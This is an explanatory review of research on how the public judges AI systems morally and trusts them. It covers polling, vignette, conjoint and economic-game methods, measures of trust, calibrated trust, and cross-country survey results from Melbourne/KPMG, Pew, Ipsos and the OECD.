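# What the public thinks of AI: research on moral judgements of AI systems and trust in them

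## What does this research study, and how?

Research on public judgements of artificial intelligence (AI) examines how ordinary people view and treat machines that make decisions or help to make them. AI has a broad meaning here. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, apply the term to any system that uses an algorithm or a statistical model to do work that usually takes human intelligence. This includes programs that sort job applications, self-driving cars and chatbots. Psychologists, economists and political scientists run most of the experiments, and polling organisations run many of the large surveys. These studies measure people's attitudes and behaviour, so a finding that patients distrust a diagnostic program doesn't show how often the program gets the diagnosis right.

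Many of these AI systems are already in use. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) cite surveys of American HR managers in which the share of organisations using AI for tasks such as hiring rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

### Three roles for a machine

Moral psychology developed through the study of judgements about humans, animals and supernatural beings. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) add intelligent machines to that list and sort the experiments by the machine's role. A machine is a *moral agent* when people judge its actions as right or wrong, as they might with a program that recommends who goes to jail. It is a *moral patient* when people think there are right and wrong ways to treat it. For instance, volunteers hesitate to strike a robot even though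 they know robots feel no pain. A machine is a *moral proxy* when one person deals with another through it. For example, a shopkeeper who lets an algorithm set her prices may end up in a price-fixing arrangement without knowing it.

These labels describe how people see a machine. Bonnefon and colleagues take no position on whether a machine can really be an agent or a patient, and they treat both as matters of degree.

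Among moral agents, researchers distinguish implicit from explicit moral machines. An implicit moral machine has no moral rules in its programming, but its mistakes can hurt someone, such as when a medical program misses a tumour or a face recognition system mistakes a passer-by for a terrorist. People want to know how often such a machine fails and who suffers when it does. An explicit moral machine has to resolve a dilemma. For example, when a kidney patient's spouse is willing to donate but is a poor match, an algorithm can look for swaps with other such couples, and it must then weigh one patient's age against another's time on the waiting list. A self-driving car can be both kinds of machine. It makes a mistake if it fails to detect a pedestrian, but when it passes between a cyclist and a truck, the room it leaves on each side affects how risk is distributed. Sensor data can't determine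 what distribution is fair, so somebody has to set the car's priorities. This is why public preferences come up in discussions of value alignment, the effort to make AI pursue goals that people endorse.

### Asking people

If a clinic used a program to decide which patients see a doctor first, the simplest way to study opinion about it would be a poll asking people whether they approve. It might find that 40% do. In a real poll, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation", and found strong support in every country. A good poll measures how common an opinion is at a given date. It does not isolate what people object to, and it lets them support every option without choosing between them. When Lundgren and Tallberg had people rate particular proposals,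 even the less popular kinds scored above the middle of the scale.

A *vignette experiment* gives better evidence of causes. Half the participants read that the program told a man with chest pain to wait, and that he then had a heart attack. The other half read the same story with a nurse in the program's place. Everyone rates how much blame the decision-maker deserves. Because participants are assigned at random, the two groups are alike on average, so a difference in blame beyond what chance would produce must come from the one detail that changed. But the result may not carry over to a program that misroutes parcels, or even to the same clinic with a different question at the end. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that people can give different answers when asked what a self-driving car should do than when asked what they would prefer as its passengers.

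In a *conjoint experiment*, participants choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features at once. The features are shuffled at random, so researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Wang and colleagues gave 1,919 American job seekers eight choices each between hiring systems. In one task, System A left the decision to the AI alone and wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants. System B had a human decide after the AI's suggestions and offered an explanation, but it wrongly rejected about 30%. Across all the tasks, people were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human decided after AI suggestions than if the AI decided alone. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised that likelihood by 28.5 points, and a right to have a human review a rejection raised it by 15.6.

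The job seekers valued the right to appeal about the same whether the system made mistakes often or rarely, which would be odd if people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. A poll could hardly have shown this. But the result doesn't prove that people value fair procedure for its own sake, because the job seekers never learned how well the appeals worked.

A feature can have a positive average effect in a conjoint experiment even if most people dislike it. Suppose an independent audit lowers the chance of choosing a system by 10 points for six out of ten job seekers, who slightly dislike audits, and raises it by 40 points for the other four, who care a great deal about them. The average effect is plus 10 points, although most of the group would rather do without audits. This average, called the average marginal component effect, combines how many people want something with how strongly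 they want it. Some researchers instead report marginal means, the share of times people chose an option when it had a given feature. In a choice between two options, 50% means that the feature made no difference on average. Lundgren and Tallberg found a gap of 12 points between rules that put safety first and rules that put innovation first, or roughly 56% against 44% if the two came up equally often.

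Polls, vignettes and conjoints all collect *stated preferences*, meaning what people say they would choose. This may differ from what they actually do, and two tests against real behaviour gave different results. Some Swiss municipalities once held referendums on individual citizenship applications, and sent voters a leaflet describing each applicant. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) presented Swiss citizens with invented applicants, described using the same kinds of facts. The best design showed two applicants side by side, and its estimates of how much each characteristic affected support were on average within about 2 percentage points of the effects in the actual votes.

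Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 made-up applications to German firms with apprenticeships to fill and recorded which applicants were invited. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey. Unlike in the Swiss study, the survey answers did not correspond well with what the employers had done, even after the researchers filtered out people who gave socially acceptable answers or made little effort. Only 16% of the employers completed the survey, so this comparison is imperfect too. Neither study involved AI. Their results may differ because Swiss voters reading a leaflet were already doing something much like answering a questionnaire, unlike recruiters with a full inbox.

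### Watching what people do

In *economic games*, participants make choices that affect how much money they receive. In the trust game in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), each participant received 100 points, convertible into cash, and decided how many to send to an AI. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the AI chose how much to return. For example, a participant who sends 60 points keeps 40, and the AI receives 180. If the AI returns 90, she finishes with 130; if it returns nothing, she finishes with 40. The researchers used the amount sent to measure trust.

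Games also make it easy to replace a human partner with a machine while keeping everything else the same. In one trust game that Bonnefon and colleagues describe, 75% of players repaid a human's trust and 34% repaid a machine's. This gap is harder to interpret because a machine has no use for money. They cite a survey of 160 such experiments, which found that 82% of the instructions never explained what would happen to the machine's earnings. A player who keeps the money may care little about machines, or may suspect, probably correctly, that money given to the machine will go back into the research budget. Bonnefon and colleagues still defend money as an acceptable stand-in, because people seem to accept that a machine can "want" it in the sense that someone programmed it to.

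An *advice-taking task* measures how far people change their answer after seeing an AI's advice. For example, a volunteer reads a patient's symptoms and rates the urgency at 40 out of 100. The AI recommends 80, and she settles on 60, so she has moved halfway. Researchers need the first answer to distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. If they know the correct answer, they can also separate *over-reliance*, accepting bad advice, from *under-reliance*, rejecting good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured reliance in this stricter way. Twenty used novices and seven used a simulated AI, so they provide little evidence about, for example, radiologists with a system they use every day. A moral dilemma usually has no agreed correct answer, so the task then measures only how much the advice influences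 people.

*Field studies* observe people who have something real at stake. For example, researchers might count how many patients give up and go home at ten clinics that installed the urgency program and ten that did not. The count measures what patients actually do, but it doesn't show why they left. If the clinics decided for themselves whether to install the program, the difference may also come from other ways in which clinics that adopt new software differ from those that don't. Random assignment removes that problem. Forster and Neugebauer ran a field experiment of this sort with job applications, varying the applicants' traits at random.

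Behavioural evidence is scarce in at least one area of this research. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on whether almost-human machines put people off, found 46 studies that relied on self-report alone and seven that measured behaviour, none of which did so during a live interaction with a machine. The shortage matters because, as Everett and colleagues report, some people say they trust an AI but do not use it, while others call it untrustworthy but follow its advice.

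### Reading the numbers

A poll's accuracy depends on how its sample is drawn. Researchers draw a *probability sample* at random from a list of addresses or telephone numbers that covers most of the population. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up, often for a reward. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three samples of each kind with official American statistics on 28 subjects. The probability samples were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Some errors were far larger, such as the opt-in samples' 16-point overestimate of the share of adults receiving food stamps. Quotas, which match a sample to the population on chosen traits, help a little. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey firm matched each national sample by age, gender and education, but this does not guarantee a match in other traits, such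 as interest in technology.

An unrepresentative sample is usually less of a problem for an experiment, because both versions of the story go to people from the same pool. The effect may still be larger or smaller in other groups.

Some respondents to online surveys may now be AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested for them on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific, where Wang and colleagues recruited their job seekers, to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Among people the researchers met in person, it was 2.4%. A person who pastes in text can also fail, so failing doesn't prove that a respondent is an AI. But including the suspect answers changed a result about moral judgements of AI, because respondents who failed rated using AI to fill in surveys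 as much more ethical than other respondents did. A study funded by Prolific found less contamination, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The rate was under 1% at twelve survey companies but, as in the first study, highest on MTurk, at about 16%. The researchers in that study suspected scripted bots more than chatbots.

Experiments that use rating scales call for one more tool. Say that readers of the clinic story give the nurse 5.0 points of blame out of 7 and the program 4.4. Whether 0.6 is a lot depends on how much individuals differ anyway. Psychologists therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely single answers spread around the average. If that is 1.5, then

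*d* = (5.0 − 4.4) / 1.5 = 0.4.

This is Cohen's *d*, the most common *standardised effect size*. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and advises comparing an effect with others in the same literature. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites lower values of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology. A *d* of 0.4 is about medium by that standard, but the two groups' answers still overlap a lot. If the answers follow a bell curve and one reader is drawn at random from each group, the one who read about the nurse assigns more blame about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ.

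The size of an estimated effect also doesn't show how certain it is. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, cutting errors from 30% to 10% had a slightly larger estimated effect than bringing in a human. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from −0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. That range includes zero, so we can't tell from the data which effect was larger.

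### Machines that do not exist yet

Bonnefon and colleagues note that some of this research concerns the "not-yet-possible", such as the moral choices of driverless cars, while most of it is catching up with machines that already exist. Studying a machine early is appealing because a technology is easiest to shape before it spreads, but researchers cannot yet check people's answers against real behaviour.

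*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes what can go wrong when researchers study people's reactions to future technology. Participants may misjudge how they would react, or fill the gaps in a short description with ideas from films and novels. The technology may also develop differently than expected. Twenty years ago, researchers asked the public about nanotechnology that would enhance the mind, but nanotechnology developed in a different direction. Society may change too, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. Virtual reality, or a hidden human playing the part of the machine, can help participants imagine a future more vividly, but it cannot correct a wrong guess about the technology or society.

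Research also struggles to catch up because AI systems keep changing. By the time a careful experiment on people's trust in a chatbot is published, hardly anyone may still use that chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one particular combination of system, people and setting.

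## What does it mean that people trust an AI?

A nurse who says she trusts the program that ranks her clinic's patients by urgency could mean several things. She may believe that it seldom gets a case wrong, or that whoever set it up was thinking of the patients, not the budget. She may be willing to let it decide on a busy night, or she may just follow its rankings most days without having thought about it. Studies of trust in AI measure all of these and call each one "trust", so two studies can reach opposite results without contradicting each other.

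Everett and colleagues propose six principles for understanding trust in AI. People infer how far to trust an AI from what they see of it, so engineers can't program trust into it. Trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are separate. Trust is about morality as well as performance. Trust varies between AI systems, between people, and with what a person stands to gain by trusting.

### From the machine to the person relying on it

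Psychologists usually describe trust as one step in a chain. A system's actual trustworthiness affects how trustworthy people think it is. That belief influences trust, the attitude of being willing to rely on the system, and trust may lead to trusting behaviour, such as following the system's advice. Most of the chain comes from a 1995 model of trust within organisations. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) fills in the first step, in which people form their beliefs about the system.

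Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so people judge it from cues, such as published test results, the company's logo or a colleague's opinion. Their judgement will be accurate only if the cues reflect the system's quality and people have access to them, notice them and give them the right weight. A humanlike design often raises trust, but a developer can give one to a system of any quality. Facts about the training data may be secret, or behind a link that nobody clicks. People who have good evidence may still weigh it badly. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people more than large-scale testing did. A nurse who once saw a diagnostic program miss a heart attack may therefore think less of it than its full record warrants. This is one cause of algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement even where an algorithm does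 as well or better.

In this model, a system's actual trustworthiness also depends on what a person needs from it. A diagnostic program with 85% accuracy may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, while an expert may reasonably insist on 95%. Trustworthiness can differ even between people with the same standard. Suppose two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want a program that classifies melanomas, a type of skin cancer, with 90% accuracy. If the program is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, only the patient with light skin should trust it. Some ethicists, by contrast, treat trustworthiness as a property of the system alone.

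Believing that a system is trustworthy doesn't always produce trust. Some people trust more readily than others, and in England those who tend to trust people also tend to trust automated technology, with a moderate correlation of about 0.45. Everett and colleagues report that extraverted, open and agreeable people tend to trust AI more, as do people who feel competent with it. Age and gender have no consistent effect. Women trusted a robot police officer more than men did, but among older people, men trusted assistive robots more than women did.

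People who trust a program don't always rely on it either. A doctor may trust the urgency program and still examine the patient herself, because a mistake could be fatal. A nurse who doubts the program may still follow it under pressure, because forty people are in the waiting room or because her colleagues all accept the rankings. A researcher who measured trust by counting how often she followed the program would wrongly record her as trusting it.

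### What the questionnaires measure

*Performance trust* is confidence that a system is capable and reliable. *Moral trust* is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. People can place moral trust in a machine that has no morals, as long as they judge it as if it did. They can also have one kind of trust in a system without the other. Autonomous weapons, for example, might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. Sincerity mattered little for early automation but became an issue with chatbots that fluently state falsehoods. Hurst and Sintov report in *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, based on four studies with 3,937 people, that trusting self-driving cars as moral agents makes people more supportive of policies related to the cars.

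Everett and colleagues list twelve questionnaires for measuring trust in AI and other automated systems. Only six include items on both performance and morality, and not all of those separate the two. The table shows five of the twelve.

| Questionnaire | Number of items | Sample item on performance | Sample item on morality | Separate moral score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation scale | 12 | "The system is reliable" | "The system has integrity" | No |
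| Human–computer trust scale | 12 | "competent and effective" | "will act in my best interest" | Yes |
| Multidimensional measure of trust | 16 | "Skilled" | "Authentic" | Yes |
| Trust in AI scale | 30 | "… is capable" | "… is sincere" | Yes |
| Short trust in automation scale | 3 | "The AI assistant is reliable" | None | No |

The trust in automation scale dates from 2000 and is still widely used. A single trust score is hard to interpret if it combines judgements of performance and morality. For example, a scale might have equal numbers of performance and moral items, each rated from 1 to 7. Someone who thinks a military drone works perfectly but is immoral would give it 7s for performance and 1s for morality, for an average of 4. Someone with no opinion who picks the midpoint on every item would also average 4. If the score for a new version rises to 5, researchers can't tell from the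 score alone whether people find it more reliable or less immoral.

Some scales also combine different steps of the chain. "The system is reliable" describes the system, whereas "I am confident in the system" describes the respondent. A researcher who adds the two scores together can't use the total to test whether believing a system is reliable leads people to trust it. Labels can also mislead. One questionnaire has a section called "purpose", which sounds moral, but its sample item, "The system is programmed specifically to complete this task", would also be true of a program built to defraud pensioners.

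Scale developers often report Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people's answers to the items rise and fall together. Alpha was 0.97 for the three-item scale in the table. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* presents a newer eight-item scale for language models, which had an alpha of 0.90 and also yields one overall score. Consistent answers may all reflect a general liking for the system, and they don't show which of its qualities people had in mind.

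Single questions about trust raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, the researchers asked participants how much they trusted the AI, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. A person could sensibly answer "fairly" to the first question, "yes" to the second and "no" to the third.

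### Which AI, and for what?

In a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half said they were willing to trust AI in general. But they trusted AI in healthcare more than AI for managing staff or generative AI, which produces text or images. When people say how much they trust "AI", their answer averages their trust in whatever systems they think of.

People also trust different AI systems for different reasons. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that better performance went with more trust in all five categories of AI it covered. The link was stronger for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for robots and chatbots that interact socially with people. Claessens and Everett then compared 20 systems directly. Both performance and morality were related to overall trust, but performance was the better indicator for systems such as Google Maps, and morality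 was the better indicator for systems such as autonomous killer drones. This fits the meta-analysis and makes sense, since little of what a map app does raises moral questions.

People's trust in the same AI can vary with the task. In *A race to belief* (2025), 102 Colombian university students chose between an AI and a human informant in 30 imagined situations. They favoured the AI for factual questions and humans for questions about relationships. The researchers fitted a model in which a person accumulates evidence for each option until there is enough to decide. The model's "drift rate" measures the direction and speed of that process, with negative values towards the AI and positive values towards the human. It averaged −1.26 for factual questions and 0.70 for social ones, so the students' preference for AI on facts was stronger than their preference for people on social matters. The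 study only covers students' choices in hypothetical scenarios, though, and preferring an AI for facts doesn't mean that they would accept its answers unchecked.

People seem to compare what a job needs with what they think an AI can offer. In a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries, respondents feared AI more in occupations where the two didn't match. Someone may worry about an AI judge but not mind the same technology checking a tax return.

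The evidence is mixed on whether explaining how a system reaches its decisions makes people trust it, as developers often hope. Everett and colleagues suggest that explanations matter more for some systems, such as a program that recommends whether to release a prisoner, than for others, such as one that draws pictures. An explanation can also reduce trust. If it shows that a program ranks patients by postcode, a sensible nurse will trust the program less. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, an explanation is a cue, and its purpose is to make people's judgement of the system more accurate.

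### Sending money to a machine

The trust game, described earlier, uses a payment instead of a rating to measure trust. The more money a player sends to the AI, hoping to get back a share of the tripled sum, the more researchers take her to trust it.

Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,077 Americans to imagine that they had $1,000 to use in a game. Their opponent was called either "Michael" or "jdrx894", and was described as a robot, as an artificial intelligence or not at all. Neither description made a difference to the amount people sent their opponent. The most trusted opponent was the robot jdrx894. But no real money was at stake, and some players may have assumed that an undescribed jdrx894 was a bot. Other games have given a different result. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large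 language models in social interactions*, found that trust, fairness and cooperation fell when a language model was involved.

Money is an awkward measure of trust in a machine because a machine has nothing to spend it on. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, asked 299 people whether bots feel a desire or need for money. Agreement averaged 25.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83.1 for humans. It was 64.6 when they were asked whether bots behave *as if* they wanted money because of their programming. Makovi and colleagues take this as support for using money in such games. The result shows that players can make sense of a machine that tries to earn money, but not that they treat its earnings like a person's.

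*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an experiment in which people were less generous to machines than to humans, especially when no other person would receive the machine's earnings. Participants chose repeatedly between a split of money that favoured themselves and one that was better for their partner. They chose the generous split about 30% of the time with a human partner. With a machine partner, this fell to 24% if another participant would receive the machine's earnings, 13% if the machine kept them and 9% if nobody got them. When the instructions didn't mention who would benefit, as in most earlier studies, participants chose the generous split 14% of the time. The machine never played the trustee, the partner who decides how much to send back, so these figures measure generosity and reciprocity more than trust. But generosity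 probably affects the trust game too, because part of what a player sends to a human may be a gift, and a player has less reason to make a gift to a program.

*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* reports that players sent bots more than half of their money on average, except for one bot with an unsettling, almost-human picture. Players usually send humans less. The paper's explanation is betrayal aversion, meaning that people hate being cheated by someone who could have been fair, but mind less when a machine keeps the money. If so, a player may send an AI more than a human without expecting it to treat them better. The same study gives some support for using the game to measure trust. Players could also simply give the bot money, and the amount they gave correlated only weakly (at most 0.26) with the amount they sent in the trust game,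 so generosity towards the bot can't explain much of the variation in what players sent.

The instructions can also make players' choices hard to interpret. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, participants were told that the AI would try to maximise its own points. In a single round, such an AI should return nothing, so a player who takes the instructions literally should send nothing. A player who sends more than that doubts the instructions, hopes the AI will be nice or hasn't thought it through.

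The game also measures something closer to moral trust, because sending money back takes no skill and the player is betting on the AI's fairness. The nurse's decision to accept a ranking depends much more on whether the program is competent, so we may learn little about one situation from a result in the other.

### Using what one does not trust

Large surveys show a wide gap between trust in AI and use of it. Ipsos (2026) found that a strong majority of people around the world, including two in three of those under 35, say they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. In the United States, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then declined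 while reported use kept rising.

People can use a tool without trusting it, so this needn't be a contradiction. "Don't always trust" is a mild statement, which people could make about their colleagues. An office worker who asks a chatbot for a draft and corrects it herself risks only a few minutes. In Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, an American survey, only 29% of AI users said they don't check the AI's work because they trust it. Some of the rest presumably check, and others may not because they're in a hurry, but the poll doesn't separate them. People also trusted AI more for some things than others. Among Americans familiar with AI, 89% trusted it to be fast, but trust began to drop on privacy.

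Data on how people use chatbots suggest the same thing. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. No more than a quarter of adults use them for medical advice, and one in ten use them for emotional support. People may avoid relying on a chatbot where a mistake would do harm, but they may also need help with work more often than they need medical advice.

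Everett and colleagues suggest that people who trust an AI may also avoid using it, because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. Self-interest can lead people to use an AI whatever they think of it. In one set of experiments, people cheated more in a die-rolling task when they could hand the decision to an opaque algorithm. Their willingness to delegate is little evidence that they thought the algorithm honest, and they may have preferred that it wasn't. For this reason, Everett and colleagues warn policymakers not to take widespread use as a sign of public trust or acceptance. The warning applies equally to companies that quote their user numbers.

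### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think the whole research programme rests on a mistake, and one has called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, traces the objection to decades of philosophical work on trust between people. In a stock example from the philosopher Annette Baier, Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his punctual daily walk to tell the time. If he had stayed in bed one morning, he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never committed to walking on schedule for them. On this view, trust requires more than reliance, such as a belief in the other party's good will or commitment. A machine has neither, so a person can rely on it but can't trust it.

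Psychologists can accept all of this and still study trust in AI. Experiments can test whether people treat an AI as if it could deserve trust in the full sense, whether or not it can. People apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. In virtual reality, they adjust their moral judgements to match those of AI characters, as they do with a group of humans. Landes, Claessens and Everett (2026) found that people think it makes sense to talk about trusting an AI, but find it odd to talk about trusting the moon or a number. The participants also thought that an AI is the kind of thing that can have good intentions.

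The comparison with the moon is weaker evidence than the belief in good intentions, because people also say they trust a rope or a phone battery without meaning that it wishes them well. But if many people believe that an AI wishes them well, the philosophers' worry becomes more practical, because those people may expect a loyalty that the system can't give. Critics add that talk of trustworthy machines draws attention away from the companies responsible for them.

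Philosophers disagree about the remedy. *Keep Trusting* defends the idea of trustworthy AI as a way to capture the ethical side of how people design and use these systems. The dispute suggests that survey researchers could usefully check whether people trust a system's developers as well as the system itself. One questionnaire on Everett and colleagues' list includes the item "The developers are trustworthy". This is a sensible question even by the strictest philosophical standard, and respondents may well answer it differently from "I trust the system".

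### Why more trust is not the aim

Suppose the urgency program ranks 95% of adults with chest pain correctly, but only 60% of small children with a fever. A nurse with *calibrated trust*, trust that matches how trustworthy the system is, would usually follow it for the adults and assess the children herself. A nurse who trusted it moderately in every case would second-guess its rankings of the adults and miss its mistakes with the children. A campaign to make both nurses trust the program more could harm children.

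Schlicker and colleagues note that people who overestimate a system become less vigilant, while people who underestimate it ignore good advice. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* likewise treats misplaced trust and misplaced distrust as separate failures. In experiments, people have trusted AI too much when making risky financial decisions, telling enemy fighters from civilians and identifying food. Everett and colleagues therefore want developers to aim for trustworthy systems, whether or not this makes people trust them more. A certificate on a system's packaging can raise trust without improving the system.

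A poll therefore can't show whether the public trusts AI too much or too little. If trust in medical chatbots rises from 40% to 60%, whether that is good or bad news depends on whether the chatbots deserve it. Researchers need to know how well a system works, and for whom, before they can judge whether its users are right to trust it.

Keeping trust perfectly calibrated at every moment may not be the best policy. Someone who stops using a program after a bad month won't find out that the next version is better, unless she occasionally trusts it more than its record justifies. *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* argues for some kind of exception, though its evidence comes from a trust game with only 44 players.

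Calibrated trust also doesn't determine whether people want an AI to do a job. Parents might know that an AI teaches and grades as well as a human teacher, and trust it accordingly, but still want their children to have a human teacher.

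## How much does trust in AI differ between countries?

In one large online survey, 79% of respondents in Nigeria were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 25% in Finland. The actual gap between the two populations may be smaller, because most of the Nigerian respondents had university degrees. Pollsters who reached a broader public by phone or in person found a much smaller divide between richer and poorer countries. People in different countries may also use the same rating scale differently.

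### The main surveys

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures. They come from the global survey mentioned earlier, which the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, with just over 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Respondents came from online panels, and the samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and region.

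Each respondent read about one kind of AI, chosen at random: AI in general, generative AI, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI for medical diagnosis and treatment. The trust questions had the form "How willing are you to trust AI?", with answers from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". Some asked about particular acts, such as relying on an AI's output or giving it personal information. The published percentages include everyone who answered above the midpoint, even those only "somewhat willing".

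By this measure, 46% of people trusted AI. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones, as the International Monetary Fund classifies them. Trust was highest in Nigeria, followed by India at 76%, and Japan had the second-lowest figure, 28%. But the two groups overlap. In Poland, which counts as an emerging economy, only 41% were willing to trust AI, compared with more than half in the advanced economies of Norway, Spain, Israel and Singapore.

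*Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), by the polling company Ipsos, reports that an average of 52% of people across 30 countries were excited about products and services that use AI, and 53% were nervous about them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, gives more detail on the survey, which questioned 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Respondents said whether they agreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

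*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, by phone in most of the richer countries and face to face in most of the poorer ones. It surveyed another 5,023 adults in the United States in June. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% felt both equally. The share who were mainly concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. The share who were mainly excited was highest in Israel, at 29%.

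### Better service, but not fairer

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The OECD asked people to think about how government agencies could use AI in the future, and then asked, "how confident are you that they will achieve the following outcomes?" People answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and the OECD counted 6 or more as confident.

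| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Thirty-five percent of people were not confident of any of the six items, while 22% were confident of five or six. Some of the people who were not confident may have been unsure rather than distrustful, because about one in ten answered "don't know" to each item and others chose the midpoint.

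The order of the answers resembles the distinction between performance trust and moral trust. Someone can expect a program to process her benefit claim faster but also to leak her data. Gillespie and colleagues found the same pattern for AI outside government: 65% of people thought AI systems were technically able, but only 52% thought they were safe and ethical. The difference appeared in every country. In Finland, half thought AI systems provided a helpful service and a third thought them safe and secure. In Egypt, the figures were 83% and 72%.

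Countries differed in how much they expected of government AI, but the pattern did not match the Melbourne survey's. In Norway, Estonia, Latvia, Ireland, the United Kingdom and several other countries, more than 40% of people had low confidence in it. South Koreans and the Swiss were more positive. In the Melbourne survey, however, Norwegians were among the most trusting people in any advanced economy, and at least 65% of them had confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest.

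Part of this contradiction may come from differences in scoring. Gillespie and colleagues counted "moderate confidence", the middle of five answers, as confidence, while the OECD counted the middle of eleven answers as neutral. A Norwegian who chose the middle answer in both surveys would therefore count as confident in the first but neutral in the second.

### The same countries in two surveys

The next table compares eight countries that both the Melbourne team and Pew surveyed. The first column of figures gives the Melbourne team's average for trust, and the other two give Pew's percentages.

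| Country | Average trust in AI, from 1 to 7 | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 24% | 20% |
| India | 5.2 | 19% | 16% |
| Brazil | 4.4 | 48% | 10% |
| South Korea | 4.1 | 16% | 22% |
| United States | 3.8 | 50% | 10% |
| Australia | 3.6 | 49% | 13% |
| Germany | 3.5 | 29% | 17% |
| Japan | 3.5 | 28% | 16% |

Brazilians trust AI more than people in most other countries do, but are nearly as concerned about it as Americans. Germans and Japanese are near the bottom for trust but are less concerned than people in most other countries. Across the 23 countries included in both surveys, the correlation between average trust and the share of people who are mainly concerned is about −0.39. Without India and Nigeria, it is about −0.12, which is close to no relationship.

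The divide between emerging and advanced economies is also smaller in Pew's data. If we sort Pew's 25 countries into the same two groups, the median share who are mainly excited is about 16% in both. The median share who are mainly concerned is 32% in the emerging economies and 37% in the advanced ones. More people in poorer countries gave no answer, but excluding people who didn't answer only changes the median share who are excited to about 18% in emerging economies and 16% in advanced ones.

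The surveys can differ this much and both be right, because their questions were different. A person can be willing to rely on a chatbot and still worry about how AI will affect her children's schooling. In the Melbourne survey itself, 75% of Brazilians said they were worried about AI.

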